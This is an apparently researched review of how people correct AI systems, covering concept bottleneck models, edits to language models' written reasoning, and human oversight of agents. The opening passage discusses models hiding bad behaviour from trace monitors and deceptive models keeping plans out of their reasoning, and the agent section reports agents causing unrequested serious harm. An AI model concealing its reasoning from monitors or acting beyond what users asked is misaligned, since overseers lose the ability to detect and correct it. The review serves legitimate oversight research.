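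Mowshowitz extends the warning to indirect pressure. Developers who fix only the flaws a monitor finds may leave a model with flaws the monitor can't detect. If users see the traces when they rate answers, their ratings also reward traces that look good. To avoid this, a company could withhold traces that are unsafe to show, without training the model to make its traces presentable. The indirect effect is more speculative, since OpenAI's researchers said they had found no empirical evidence of it.

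This argument conflicts directly with two proposals for more influence. Barez's plan to adjust a diagnostic model until a second model stops reporting hair color uses the results of an inspection to train the model being inspected. Ought's supervision of individual steps seems to make the same mistake, though the two sides may mean different things by a step. People can directly judge a step that is a piece of work later steps depend on, such as a list of relevant studies. If a step is a sentence in a reasoning trace, the model may be able to change the sentence without changing the underlying computation.

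The rule has limits, too. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, cautions that leaving traces alone is not a complete solution, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its plans out of them. A warning is also useless if nobody may act on it. Developers can still refuse to release a model or investigate what caused the behavior, but a fix that draws on the warning brings back some of the pressure the rule is meant to avoid. Finally, the argument applies only to training, because an edit to a trace or to activations in a single run does not train the model unless developers later use it as training data.

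### Questions that divide the two sides

- When a system is usually right, can people fix more of its answers than they break, and can anyone tell beforehand which answers they should change?
- Does AI help people notice a system's mistakes, or does it lead them to repeat those mistakes?
- What does it cost in accuracy to build human concepts and reasoning into a model, and does that cost grow as models improve?
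- Do people need to intervene while a system works, or is it enough to set its goals and check its results?
- When developers train on a model's trace or activations, does the bad behavior stop, or only the signs of it?

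## Do corrections to a model's concepts improve its answers?

Concept bottleneck models are well suited to testing whether people fix more answers than they break, because the effect of each correction is immediately visible. Most experiments have simulated the person with software that takes the true concept values from a dataset's labels. These simulated corrections often raise accuracy substantially, but the few experiments with real people show smaller and less reliable gains.

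### From input to concepts to answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and showed how to apply it to an ordinary neural network. For example, to adapt a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, an engineer resizes one of its layers to have one neuron for each concept radiologists use, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space, and trains each neuron to match the radiologists' assessments. The layers up to and including this one turn the X-ray into concept values, and the later layers compute the grade from those values alone.

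Training such a model involves two losses, which are numbers that measure how wrong a prediction is. The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the true ones, and the task loss compares the final answer with the right answer. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of using them:

- In *independent* training, the two parts learn separately. The second part learns from true concept values, although in use it will receive predicted ones.
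- In *sequential* training, the first part learns first. The second part then learns from the first part's predictions, mistakes included.
- In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimizing the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. If λ is small, the network can distort its concepts whenever that improves its answers.

A person intervenes by overwriting a concept value, and the second part of the model then runs again. Suppose the second part computes the grade as 1.5 times the value for bone spurs plus the value for a narrow joint. If the model predicts 0.8 for bone spurs and 0.6 for a narrow joint, the grade is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image sets its value to 0, and the grade falls to 0.6. The value for the narrow joint stays at 0.6, even if the same flaw distorted it too.

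Koh and colleagues trained models on a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts and grades from 0 to 3. Software then replaced predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error, a measure of typical error, from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on this task. Before any correction, the joint model's error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Accuracy was lower with the concept layer on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%. Corrections also helped on CUB, but it took several to make a large difference.

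How much a correction helped depended on how the model was trained. The independent model graded X-rays slightly worse than the other two when no concepts were corrected, but best when all ten were, because its second part had learned from true concept values. In one joint model, replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error, because training had put so little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) that the neurons no longer matched their names well.

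Koh and colleagues also could not predict from a model's accuracy how much corrections would help. When they replaced the second part of the model, which turns concepts into an answer, with a simpler one that only adds up weighted concepts, accuracy before correction was about the same, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

### When a concept value means more than its name

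The failed joint model is an example of *leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what the concept's name describes. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, which both have black wings. Joint training might lead it to give "black wings" a value of 0.90 for crows and 0.99 for ravens. The second part of the model can then tell the birds apart by a difference that has nothing to do with wing color. If a birder corrects both values to 1, the concept becomes more accurate, but the second part loses the only information it had for telling the birds apart.

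Engineers can prevent much of this leakage by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 and training the two parts separately. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) write in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that rounded concepts leak much less but also make the model significantly less accurate.

Leakage is most likely when the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) studied incomplete lists with artificial data in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Correcting the concepts eliminated errors when the list was complete, but when they hid half of the concepts, about 13% of answers stayed wrong whatever they corrected. On real data, correcting every concept eliminated errors on CUB's birds but left an error rate of around 29% on SkinCon, a collection of skin images. For skin models trained sequentially or jointly, corrections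 made the answers worse on average. Shin and colleagues suspect that the list of skin concepts was too short and that the models had made up for it through leakage.

Some designers now deliberately allow leakage. A *hybrid* model has named concepts and a set of unnamed values that can carry information the named concepts miss. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that this leakage need not make corrections less effective. Several leaky designs respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage, because correcting a concept in these designs leaves the extra information in place.

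Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found a limit to this defense. They trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Some of the models had received extra training to do well once all 50 concepts were correct, and on average, correcting all 50 did not make these models worse. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point before the final correction than it had with no corrections. Few people would check 50 concepts for a single photograph, so most users would stop partway.

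Accurate corrections can do harm because errors sometimes cancel out. For example, a model might add a point if a mole has dots, subtract a point if it has a regular border, and call any mole with a score above zero malignant. Shown a harmless mole with neither feature, the model wrongly detects both. The score is 1 − 1 = 0, so the diagnosis is right. If a clinician corrects only the mistake about the border, the score rises to 1 and the model reports cancer. Correcting the dots as well would restore the right diagnosis. In a hybrid model, a predicted concept and the unnamed values can offset each other in the same way, but a person can't correct the unnamed values.

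Verghese and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing the model in training whenever one more true correction increased its loss. The share of correction orders with a harmful point fell only to 51.4%, and accuracy hardly changed (78.1% instead of 78.2%). The harm was small on average even before this change, but it is hard for a user to foresee when a true correction will make the answer worse.

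### Choosing what to correct

A person with time for only a few corrections can improve the model's answers more by choosing carefully which concepts to correct. Koh and colleagues had corrected bird concepts in random order. Shin and colleagues tried several alternatives, including starting with the concepts the model was least certain about, those with values closest to 0.5. Halving the error rate on the birds took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with this method. On the skin images, a method that estimates how much each correction would change the answer worked best, but its advantage was smaller.

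With the same total number of corrections, accuracy also rose more when they were divided unevenly across a batch of photographs than when each photograph got an equal number, since the easy ones needed little help. This suggests letting software choose the questions and having a person answer them.

A correction can also be reused. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) added a memory that stores a model's past mistakes and their corrections. When a new image closely resembles one of these mistakes, the software applies the old correction again. On altered bird photographs, this raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. The gain came from cases in which the model had identified only 5.0% of the birds correctly, so the reused corrections had few right answers to spoil. They raised accuracy on those cases to 88.7%. Fine-tuning the model raised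 overall accuracy further, to 74.7%, but took more computation.

### Corrections from an answer key

In all of these experiments, as in the ImageNet test by Shi and colleagues, software supplied the corrections from the dataset's own labels. It had the recorded value of every concept and added no mistakes of its own. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason. Their X-ray results are more realistic because most of the values came from a single radiologist, but that radiologist did not review a model's predictions and decide which to change.

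The bird labels in CUB also reveal part of the answer. Individual labels are unreliable, so researchers usually replace them with a majority vote for each species. For example, if more than half of the crows are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. The "true" values therefore describe the species rather than the bird in the photograph. Someone who could supply all of these values would in effect already know the species, which helps explain how corrections could bring the error rate to zero.

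Because of the same shortcut, a birder who correctly enters what a photograph shows can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on majority labels may recognize these exceptions only if their underparts are marked as black.

A third problem is that when a feature isn't visible in a photograph, researchers commonly set its concept to zero, as if the bird lacked the feature. Shin and colleagues applied this rule to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rate rose to more than seven times its original level.

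People also make mistakes when they correct a model's concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared designs that rely on their concepts to different degrees, and found that those that relied on them more gained more from right corrections and lost more from wrong ones. Preventing leakage makes a model rely more on its concepts, so it also makes it more important that the corrections are right.

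In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) asked eight machine learning researchers and engineers to repair two faults in CLIP by suppressing components inside it. The model misnamed an object when a word was written on it, and it gave women lower-status job titles than men. All eight participants corrected both faults, some without identifying the cause. But the tool showed them the true label, so they could try one component after another until the model gave the right answer. Participants also warned that a change that corrects the answer for one image might have unintended effects elsewhere.

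### What people did with skin images and blackjack

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of concept bottleneck models with people who had to do the task themselves. In one of its two studies, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten skin images showed melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change those values with sliders. The model was 88.5% accurate on its test images but only 70% on the ten in the study.

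The seven practitioners who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't. Only 14 of the 93 slider changes altered the model's diagnosis, so the concepts that practitioners cared about seem to have had little influence on it.

When practitioners changed nothing, they agreed with the model on 81.8% of cases, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When they intervened, they agreed with its first diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped people trust the model about as much as it deserved. But practitioners may have used the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis and so had more reason to examine the concepts behind it. The model may also have been right more often on the cases they left alone.

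The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from a model. The model identified concepts in a picture of the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and recommended a move. Some participants had a model that chose the best move in 98.9% of test cases. For others, Furby and colleagues lowered the model's accuracy to 81.3% by training it on aces and sevens with an unfamiliar design. Half of the participants could change the concepts, and 23 of those 52 did.

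Players agreed with the model 86.7% of the time when they had intervened and 77.1% when they had not. Furby and colleagues take agreement as a sign of trust. But the 86.7% includes matches with any answer the model gave, before or after the player's changes. When players intervened, they agreed with the model's first answer 76.7% of the time, about as often as when they did not intervene. Much of the increase therefore came from the model's answer changing to match the player's choice, which would also happen if players adjusted the sliders until the model agreed with them.

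In both studies the changes usually made the concepts more accurate, but neither study found a significant improvement in people's decisions. The blackjack results differed between the two models. Among players who saw only the concepts and the sliders, those who used the sliders chose the best move 84.3% of the time with the weaker model, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With the stronger model, players who used the sliders did worse, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%. The groups were too small for these differences to be strong evidence, but they fit the break-even formula, since the stronger model erred on about 1% of moves and the weaker one on 19%.

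The models' own recommendations changed in a similar way. After people's edits, they became less accurate for the skin model and the stronger blackjack model, and stayed as accurate or improved for the weaker one. Some of this reflects experimenting rather than failed corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 160 of the 243 changes in blackjack as adjustments, in which a player moved a slider partway or more than once, often to see how the model's output would change. Such experiments may help people understand a model, but they leave wrong values in place if people forget to undo them.

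### Larger studies and clearer conditions

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, point out several weaknesses in these studies. Each blackjack group had only 13 people, the sliders offered intermediate values for concepts that are either true or false, and no group of dermatologists worked without the model. Their own two studies had 705 participants. One group of people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts, which people could switch on or off with a click, and it was right on exactly eight of the ten items each person saw. The table shows the share of items that participants classified correctly:

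| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change the concepts added little beyond letting them see the concepts. On the emails, people were about as accurate when they changed the concepts (82%) as when they didn't (83%). On the sparrows, they were more accurate when they changed them (88%, against 79% when they didn't).

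People corrected concepts more accurately for sparrows than for emails, which may explain part of this contrast. They changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones for sparrows, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. It is easier to tell whether a sparrow has a striped chest than whether an email has an "operational tone", and Bogani and colleagues had picked photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. People were also less sure of themselves with sparrows, so they had more reason to use the model. Bogani and colleagues conclude that corrections help when the task is hard for the user, the concepts are easy to identify, and the user makes the effort to intervene.

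The last condition often failed, since about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% of people who saw only the model's answer. But the people who intervened may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole increase, because excluding inactive participants made no difference on the emails. Effort may matter more on an unfamiliar task, though.

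People who could change the sparrow concepts correctly identified 60% of the birds that the model got wrong, but misidentified 11% of those it got right. As a rough estimate, people with these rates would improve a model that is less than about 85% accurate and harm a more accurate one. Bogani and colleagues' model was 80% accurate, which left room for a small gain, and the group reached 83%.

### Language models with named concepts

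A language model has to write about almost anything, so it needs more than the six concepts that may be enough to separate two sparrows. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model built around named concepts, which engineers can strengthen or suppress while it writes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study by other researchers, reports that the model has 33,732 named concepts. The company's technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), reports that the model scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train.

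According to the outline in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), Steerling-8B's output draws on three parts: named concepts, concepts learned without labels, and a remainder that neither kind captures. If an engineer suppresses a named concept, the same information could survive in the other two parts, as it could in a hybrid model.

In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs reports using the model's concepts to make it safer. The company took prompts about subjects such as weapons, self-harm and manipulation from a dataset called WildGuard. Without intervention, 80% of the prompts led to a harmful response. The company then combined two kinds of edit. One suppresses the concepts that are active when the model writes something harmful. The other imposes the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" on the model's response. Together,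 the edits reduced the share of harmful responses to 29%.

The company reports no break rate and no test on harmless prompts, where the second edit could just as easily turn a good answer into a refusal. Someone would therefore have to decide which prompts need that edit, and software that could do this reliably could also refuse those prompts without touching the model's concepts. Suppressing a harmful concept is closer to how a concept bottleneck is meant to work, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the suppression.

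Guide Labs also says its edits worked better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. However, the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA, not Steerling-8B, so differences between the two models may account for some of the gap. The company doesn't say how many prompts it used. Steerling-8B is also a base model, with no training to follow instructions or refuse requests, so there were unusually many harmful responses to fix. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

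*Interpretability without actionability* also replaced concept values in Steerling-8B. According to its title, such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". Both findings could be right, because pushing a model toward one stock refusal is easier than correcting a wrong answer.

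## Does editing a model's written reasoning improve its answers?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, people can correct it in ordinary language, and they have more to correct than in a fixed list of concepts. Researchers report large gains from such corrections. In most of the experiments, however, the person could probably have solved the problem alone, or software with the answer key made the corrections instead. When people had to find a stronger model's own errors, they missed most of them.

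### How an edit works

Software first splits the model's written reasoning into steps. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) splits it at the blank lines that reasoning models usually leave between steps. A person then changes, deletes or adds a step, the software discards the steps that follow, and the model continues from the edited text.

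*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user changed a model's answer by deleting a step from its reasoning. The model was asked how many legs are on a farm after a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens. It correctly worked out that 9 cows have 36 legs and 31 chickens have 62, which makes 98, but then added two legs for the farmer and answered 100. The user deleted the step about the farmer, which left 98 as the answer.

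Deleting was enough because the mistake came last. Suppose the model had instead miscounted the chickens, writing 23 + 8 = 32. It would then have calculated 64 chicken legs and a total of 100. When the user changes 32 to 31, the software removes the later results, and the model recomputes them as 62 and 98.

### A large gain on school mathematics

Vis-CoT displays a model's written reasoning as a graph in which users can mark steps as wrong, delete them or add their own. Pather and colleagues tested it with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023, and 24 people recruited from a university with backgrounds in computer science or related fields. Some used Vis-CoT, while others could read the reasoning but only accept the answer or have the model start again. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 74.8% without editing and 91.7% with it. With editing, accuracy was also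 14.6 percentage points higher on general-knowledge questions and 24 points higher on planning tasks such as scheduling a conference.

The unedited answers were wrong on 25.2% of the GSM8K problems, so editing must have fixed at least 67% of those wrong answers. But Pather and colleagues did not test people working alone. Their participants could probably solve most school mathematics problems without a model, and they had time to do so, since they spent nearly five minutes on the average task. Someone who solves a problem by hand and then edits the trace until the model gives the same answer gets the same score as someone whose small correction leads the model to the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the person and the model did better together than the person would have done alone.

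Models have also improved since then. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) measured 95.3% on GSM8K for Llama 3.3-70B without human help, higher than Llama 2 scored with it. Llama 3.3-70B is now far behind the leading models. At its 4.7% error rate, edits that fixed 67% of errors would raise accuracy only if they turned fewer than about 3.3% of right answers wrong. Pather and colleagues do not report how often their edits did that.

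### Finding an error and repairing it

To correct a trace, a person has to notice an error and then write something that leads the model to the right answer. Vis-CoT's accuracy figures measure these two steps together.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how well people find errors in a model's reasoning. They asked 125 undergraduates to each judge ten solutions to GSM8K problems and identify the faulty step in any that were wrong. One group read ordinary text. The others saw the same reasoning in an interactive format with color-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the steps.

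| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students using any of the three interactive formats were significantly more accurate than those reading ordinary text, although the differences in speed could be due to chance. But nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every one would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. The judgments therefore provide little evidence about how often people reject a correct solution, which matters most when the model is usually right. The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because it is harder to guess which step is wrong. However, the errors were planted and came from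 a prepared dataset, and nobody had to correct them.

Schröppel measured finding errors and repairing them separately, using real errors made by Llama 3.3-70B. Each of 80 participants recruited online checked four solutions, two right and two wrong. If they rejected a solution, they wrote feedback at the step they judged faulty, and the model rewrote the rest. One group saw ordinary traces, while the other saw traces divided into self-contained steps, with links showing which steps depended on which.

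People found the structured traces easier to use and more useful, but didn't perform better with them. They judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary traces, when guessing would give 50%. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured traces caught an error, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary ones. Among those who did, the average repair rate was 36% with structured traces and 60% with ordinary ones. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Schröppel suspects that the structured traces were too long, at about three times the length of ordinary ones.

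These figures mean that people fixed at most 13% of the wrong answers with structured traces and at most about a third with ordinary ones. Vis-CoT's users fixed at least 67%. The participants, tools and errors all differed. Llama 2 often made simple arithmetic mistakes, while Llama 3.3 gets most school problems right, and its few mistakes may be harder to spot. This fits the suspicion that fix rates fall as models improve.

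Software may soon do more of the work of finding mistakes in written reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues report results on a test in which a model has to locate the first mistake in a trace. In multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 found it in 44% of cases and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 found it in 91%. In word sorting, o3 found it in only 64%.

### Editing the trace or sending another message

A user who spots a mistake in a model's reasoning can edit the reasoning or point out the mistake in the chat. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, compared the two approaches on 20,000 hard questions in mathematics and science. The model, Qwen-VL-Max, got 54.2% right on its own. One round of corrections by chat raised this to 65.2%, and one round of editing the reasoning raised it to 74.9%. Editing thus fixed 45% of the wrong answers, and chat fixed 24%. After four rounds the gap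 had narrowed, with editing at 86.7% and chat at 80.4%.

When a person points out a mistake in chat, the model can acknowledge it and then repeat it. Editing out the faulty text is not enough either, because a model tends to continue almost the same text in almost the same way. Deep Interaction therefore processes the edited trace before the model receives it. The software highlights the person's changes, shortens the text before them, removes most of the text after them and hides the numbers. A second model then condenses the result into a hint. Without the text processing, the correction score on a set of Chinese university entrance questions fell by 23%, so much of the benefit came from how the software processed the edit.

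Most of the corrections also came from an AI judge rather than from people. The judge could see the standard answers, so it worked from an answer key, as the simulated corrections to concept models did. It left right answers alone, so the results can't show how often a correction would turn a right answer wrong. In a check with university students on 200 problems that the model had failed, one round of correction fixed only 10, but four rounds fixed 172. Each round also gives the model another attempt, which could fix some answers even if the correction were useless. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong edit and then justify it.

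*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) describes a planned study that will compare targeted edits with follow-up messages among ordinary chatbot users. The study will make the comparison fairer by letting the model generate the same amount of text in both conditions. It will also record how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice.

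People can also intervene without writing any corrections. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, built Think-with-Me, which pauses a model when it writes a word such as "wait". Such words often mark the start of another check or a new approach, which helps if the model hasn't found the answer but can lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. At each pause, a person or another AI model judges whether the reasoning is sound and whether it has reached an answer. The software then inserts feedback based on that judgment into the reasoning trace, such as an instruction to finish.

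Five graduate students pressed buttons to give this feedback on 90 questions from each of six tests. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, their feedback raised accuracy from 44.4% to 61.6%, and feedback from an AI model raised it to 65.6%. The students' feedback led to higher accuracy than the AI's on two of the six tests and lower on the other four.

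However, the comparison measures the combined effect of feedback and extra training. Wang and colleagues had trained only the model that received feedback, teaching it to use the feedback and to reason more briefly. In a larger test on the same competition, which used only AI feedback, the untrained model scored 40.0% without feedback and 33.8% with it. The trained model scored 73.9% with feedback. Interrupting a model with feedback may therefore lower its score if it hasn't been trained to use that feedback.

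### Questions without a right answer

Editing may help more when the model lacks information that only the user has. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built Hippo, an interface that displays the model's reasoning as a tree and lets users edit it before they see the answer. It also pauses to show questions about the model's assumptions, such as the budget for a trip. Sixteen people used Hippo and a plain editable trace to get advice from DeepSeek-R1 on personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline.

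On a seven-point scale, people's sense of control averaged 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain trace. Their confidence in a possible decision rose from 5.06 to 6.06. Their satisfaction with the advice did not differ significantly (6.06 and 5.50). The study had no right answer to compare against, so it can't show whether the added confidence was justified.

People rarely edited the reasoning unless Hippo prompted them with a question. With the plain trace, only four participants typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said they knew they could edit but didn't know where to start. Hippo's questions may therefore have mattered more than the ability to edit. A chatbot could ask the same questions without showing its reasoning, but Pang and colleagues did not test this. One participant also took frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

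### Does the answer depend on the text?

In a basic concept bottleneck model, the answer depends only on the concepts, so a correction always enters the computation. A language model can also use the question itself, so it may reach its answer without using the edited step. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues observed models giving right answers after wrong steps. In those cases, correcting the steps can't improve the answer and might make it wrong.

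*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace *faithful* when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. Researchers commonly test this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. *LIFT* (2025), which also trains models to rely more on their steps, expresses the effect as a number:

faithfulness of a step = log p(answer | question, original trace) − log p(answer | question, changed trace)

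Here p is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. If changing a step lowers p from 80% to 20%, the score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. If p stays at 80%, the score is zero, and the change had no measurable effect.

The results vary between models. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) tested two models that answer questions about sound recordings. The researchers cut the models' written reasoning short, reworded it or inserted an error, and found that both models' answers were highly faithful to the reasoning.

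Von Recum and colleagues found that text-based reasoning models were much harder to mislead. They took correct reasoning traces from nine open models and altered them at five points, for instance by adding a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times. In most conditions, the models nearly always recovered, meaning that most of their attempts reached the right answer. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and larger models recovered better than smaller ones.

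This suggests that a user's mistaken edit will often do little harm, which would keep the break rate low. But a model that can recover from a wrong step might also undo a correct one. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so their experiment doesn't show how often a correct step fixes a wrong trace.

Even when a model recovered from a mistake in its trace, the answer may still have depended on the trace as a whole, because models often recovered by writing phrases such as "let me check" and fixing the mistake in later steps. Rewording a trace tended to remove such expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell even though the content was meant to stay the same. A user who only wants to tidy up a trace could therefore make the answer worse.

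Other researchers use stricter tests. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that corrupt one step and delete all the later ones, so that they can't make up for the damage. The researchers conclude that faithfulness declines. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits that should lead to a particular new answer and checks whether the model gives it. In the farm problem, for example, changing 31 chickens to 30 should change the total from 98 to 96. If the model answers 96, it probably used the edited number. Any other new answer might mean only that the edit disrupted the reasoning.

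Users can make the same check by correcting a number in the model's reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the edit or made another mistake later, so users can't assume the answer is right just because they corrected the reasoning.

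## Can people catch and correct an agent's mistakes while it works?

An agent acts as it works, so it may delete a file or send an email before anyone notices a mistake. A person editing a reasoning trace has more time, because the model doesn't continue until the edit is finished. Most agents let people step in at almost any point, but in experiments people often failed to notice that they should, even when they were checking the agent's work. Settling requirements before the agent starts and using AI models as overseers have produced better results.

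### Five ways to intervene

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a research tool whose agent operates a web browser. Suppose someone asks it to buy museum tickets. The user can edit its plan so that it prefers the museums' official websites, take over the browser if it gets stuck, and approve or refuse the payment. Each way of intervening requires the person to notice something different:

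| Way to intervene | What the person has to notice | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a plan | A missing requirement or a wrong assumption | Plenty, but before the agent has met any obstacles |
| Approve an action | That this command, email or payment would do harm | Often seconds, and possibly hundreds of times |
| Interrupt | That the agent is going wrong | Until its next harmful action |
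| Take over | What the agent has already done, and how to do the next step | As long as the agent can wait |
| Review afterwards | An error in the result or in how the agent reached it | Plenty, but some harm may be permanent |

Planning gives people the most time to think, but a plan can't cover everything. When Magentic-UI compared ticket prices at the Seattle Aquarium, it assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The question arose only because the aquarium's website had a box for residents to tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking the user about every such choice would be too burdensome.

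### Approving one action at a time

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they examine plans more closely.

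To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

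The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The comparison also included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people or the automated check would block harmless ones. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

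Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the harm and the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. But the figures don't show whether they interrupted at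 the right moments, and an agent that runs longer between requests also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt.

### Testing an agent's code

People might catch more mistakes with more time and better tools than a permission request offers. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. On the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a *silent defect* that broke a requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

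In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far their checking got:

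| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realize what the result meant.

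Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. On 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. They also spent longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), although some of that time probably went into the repair.

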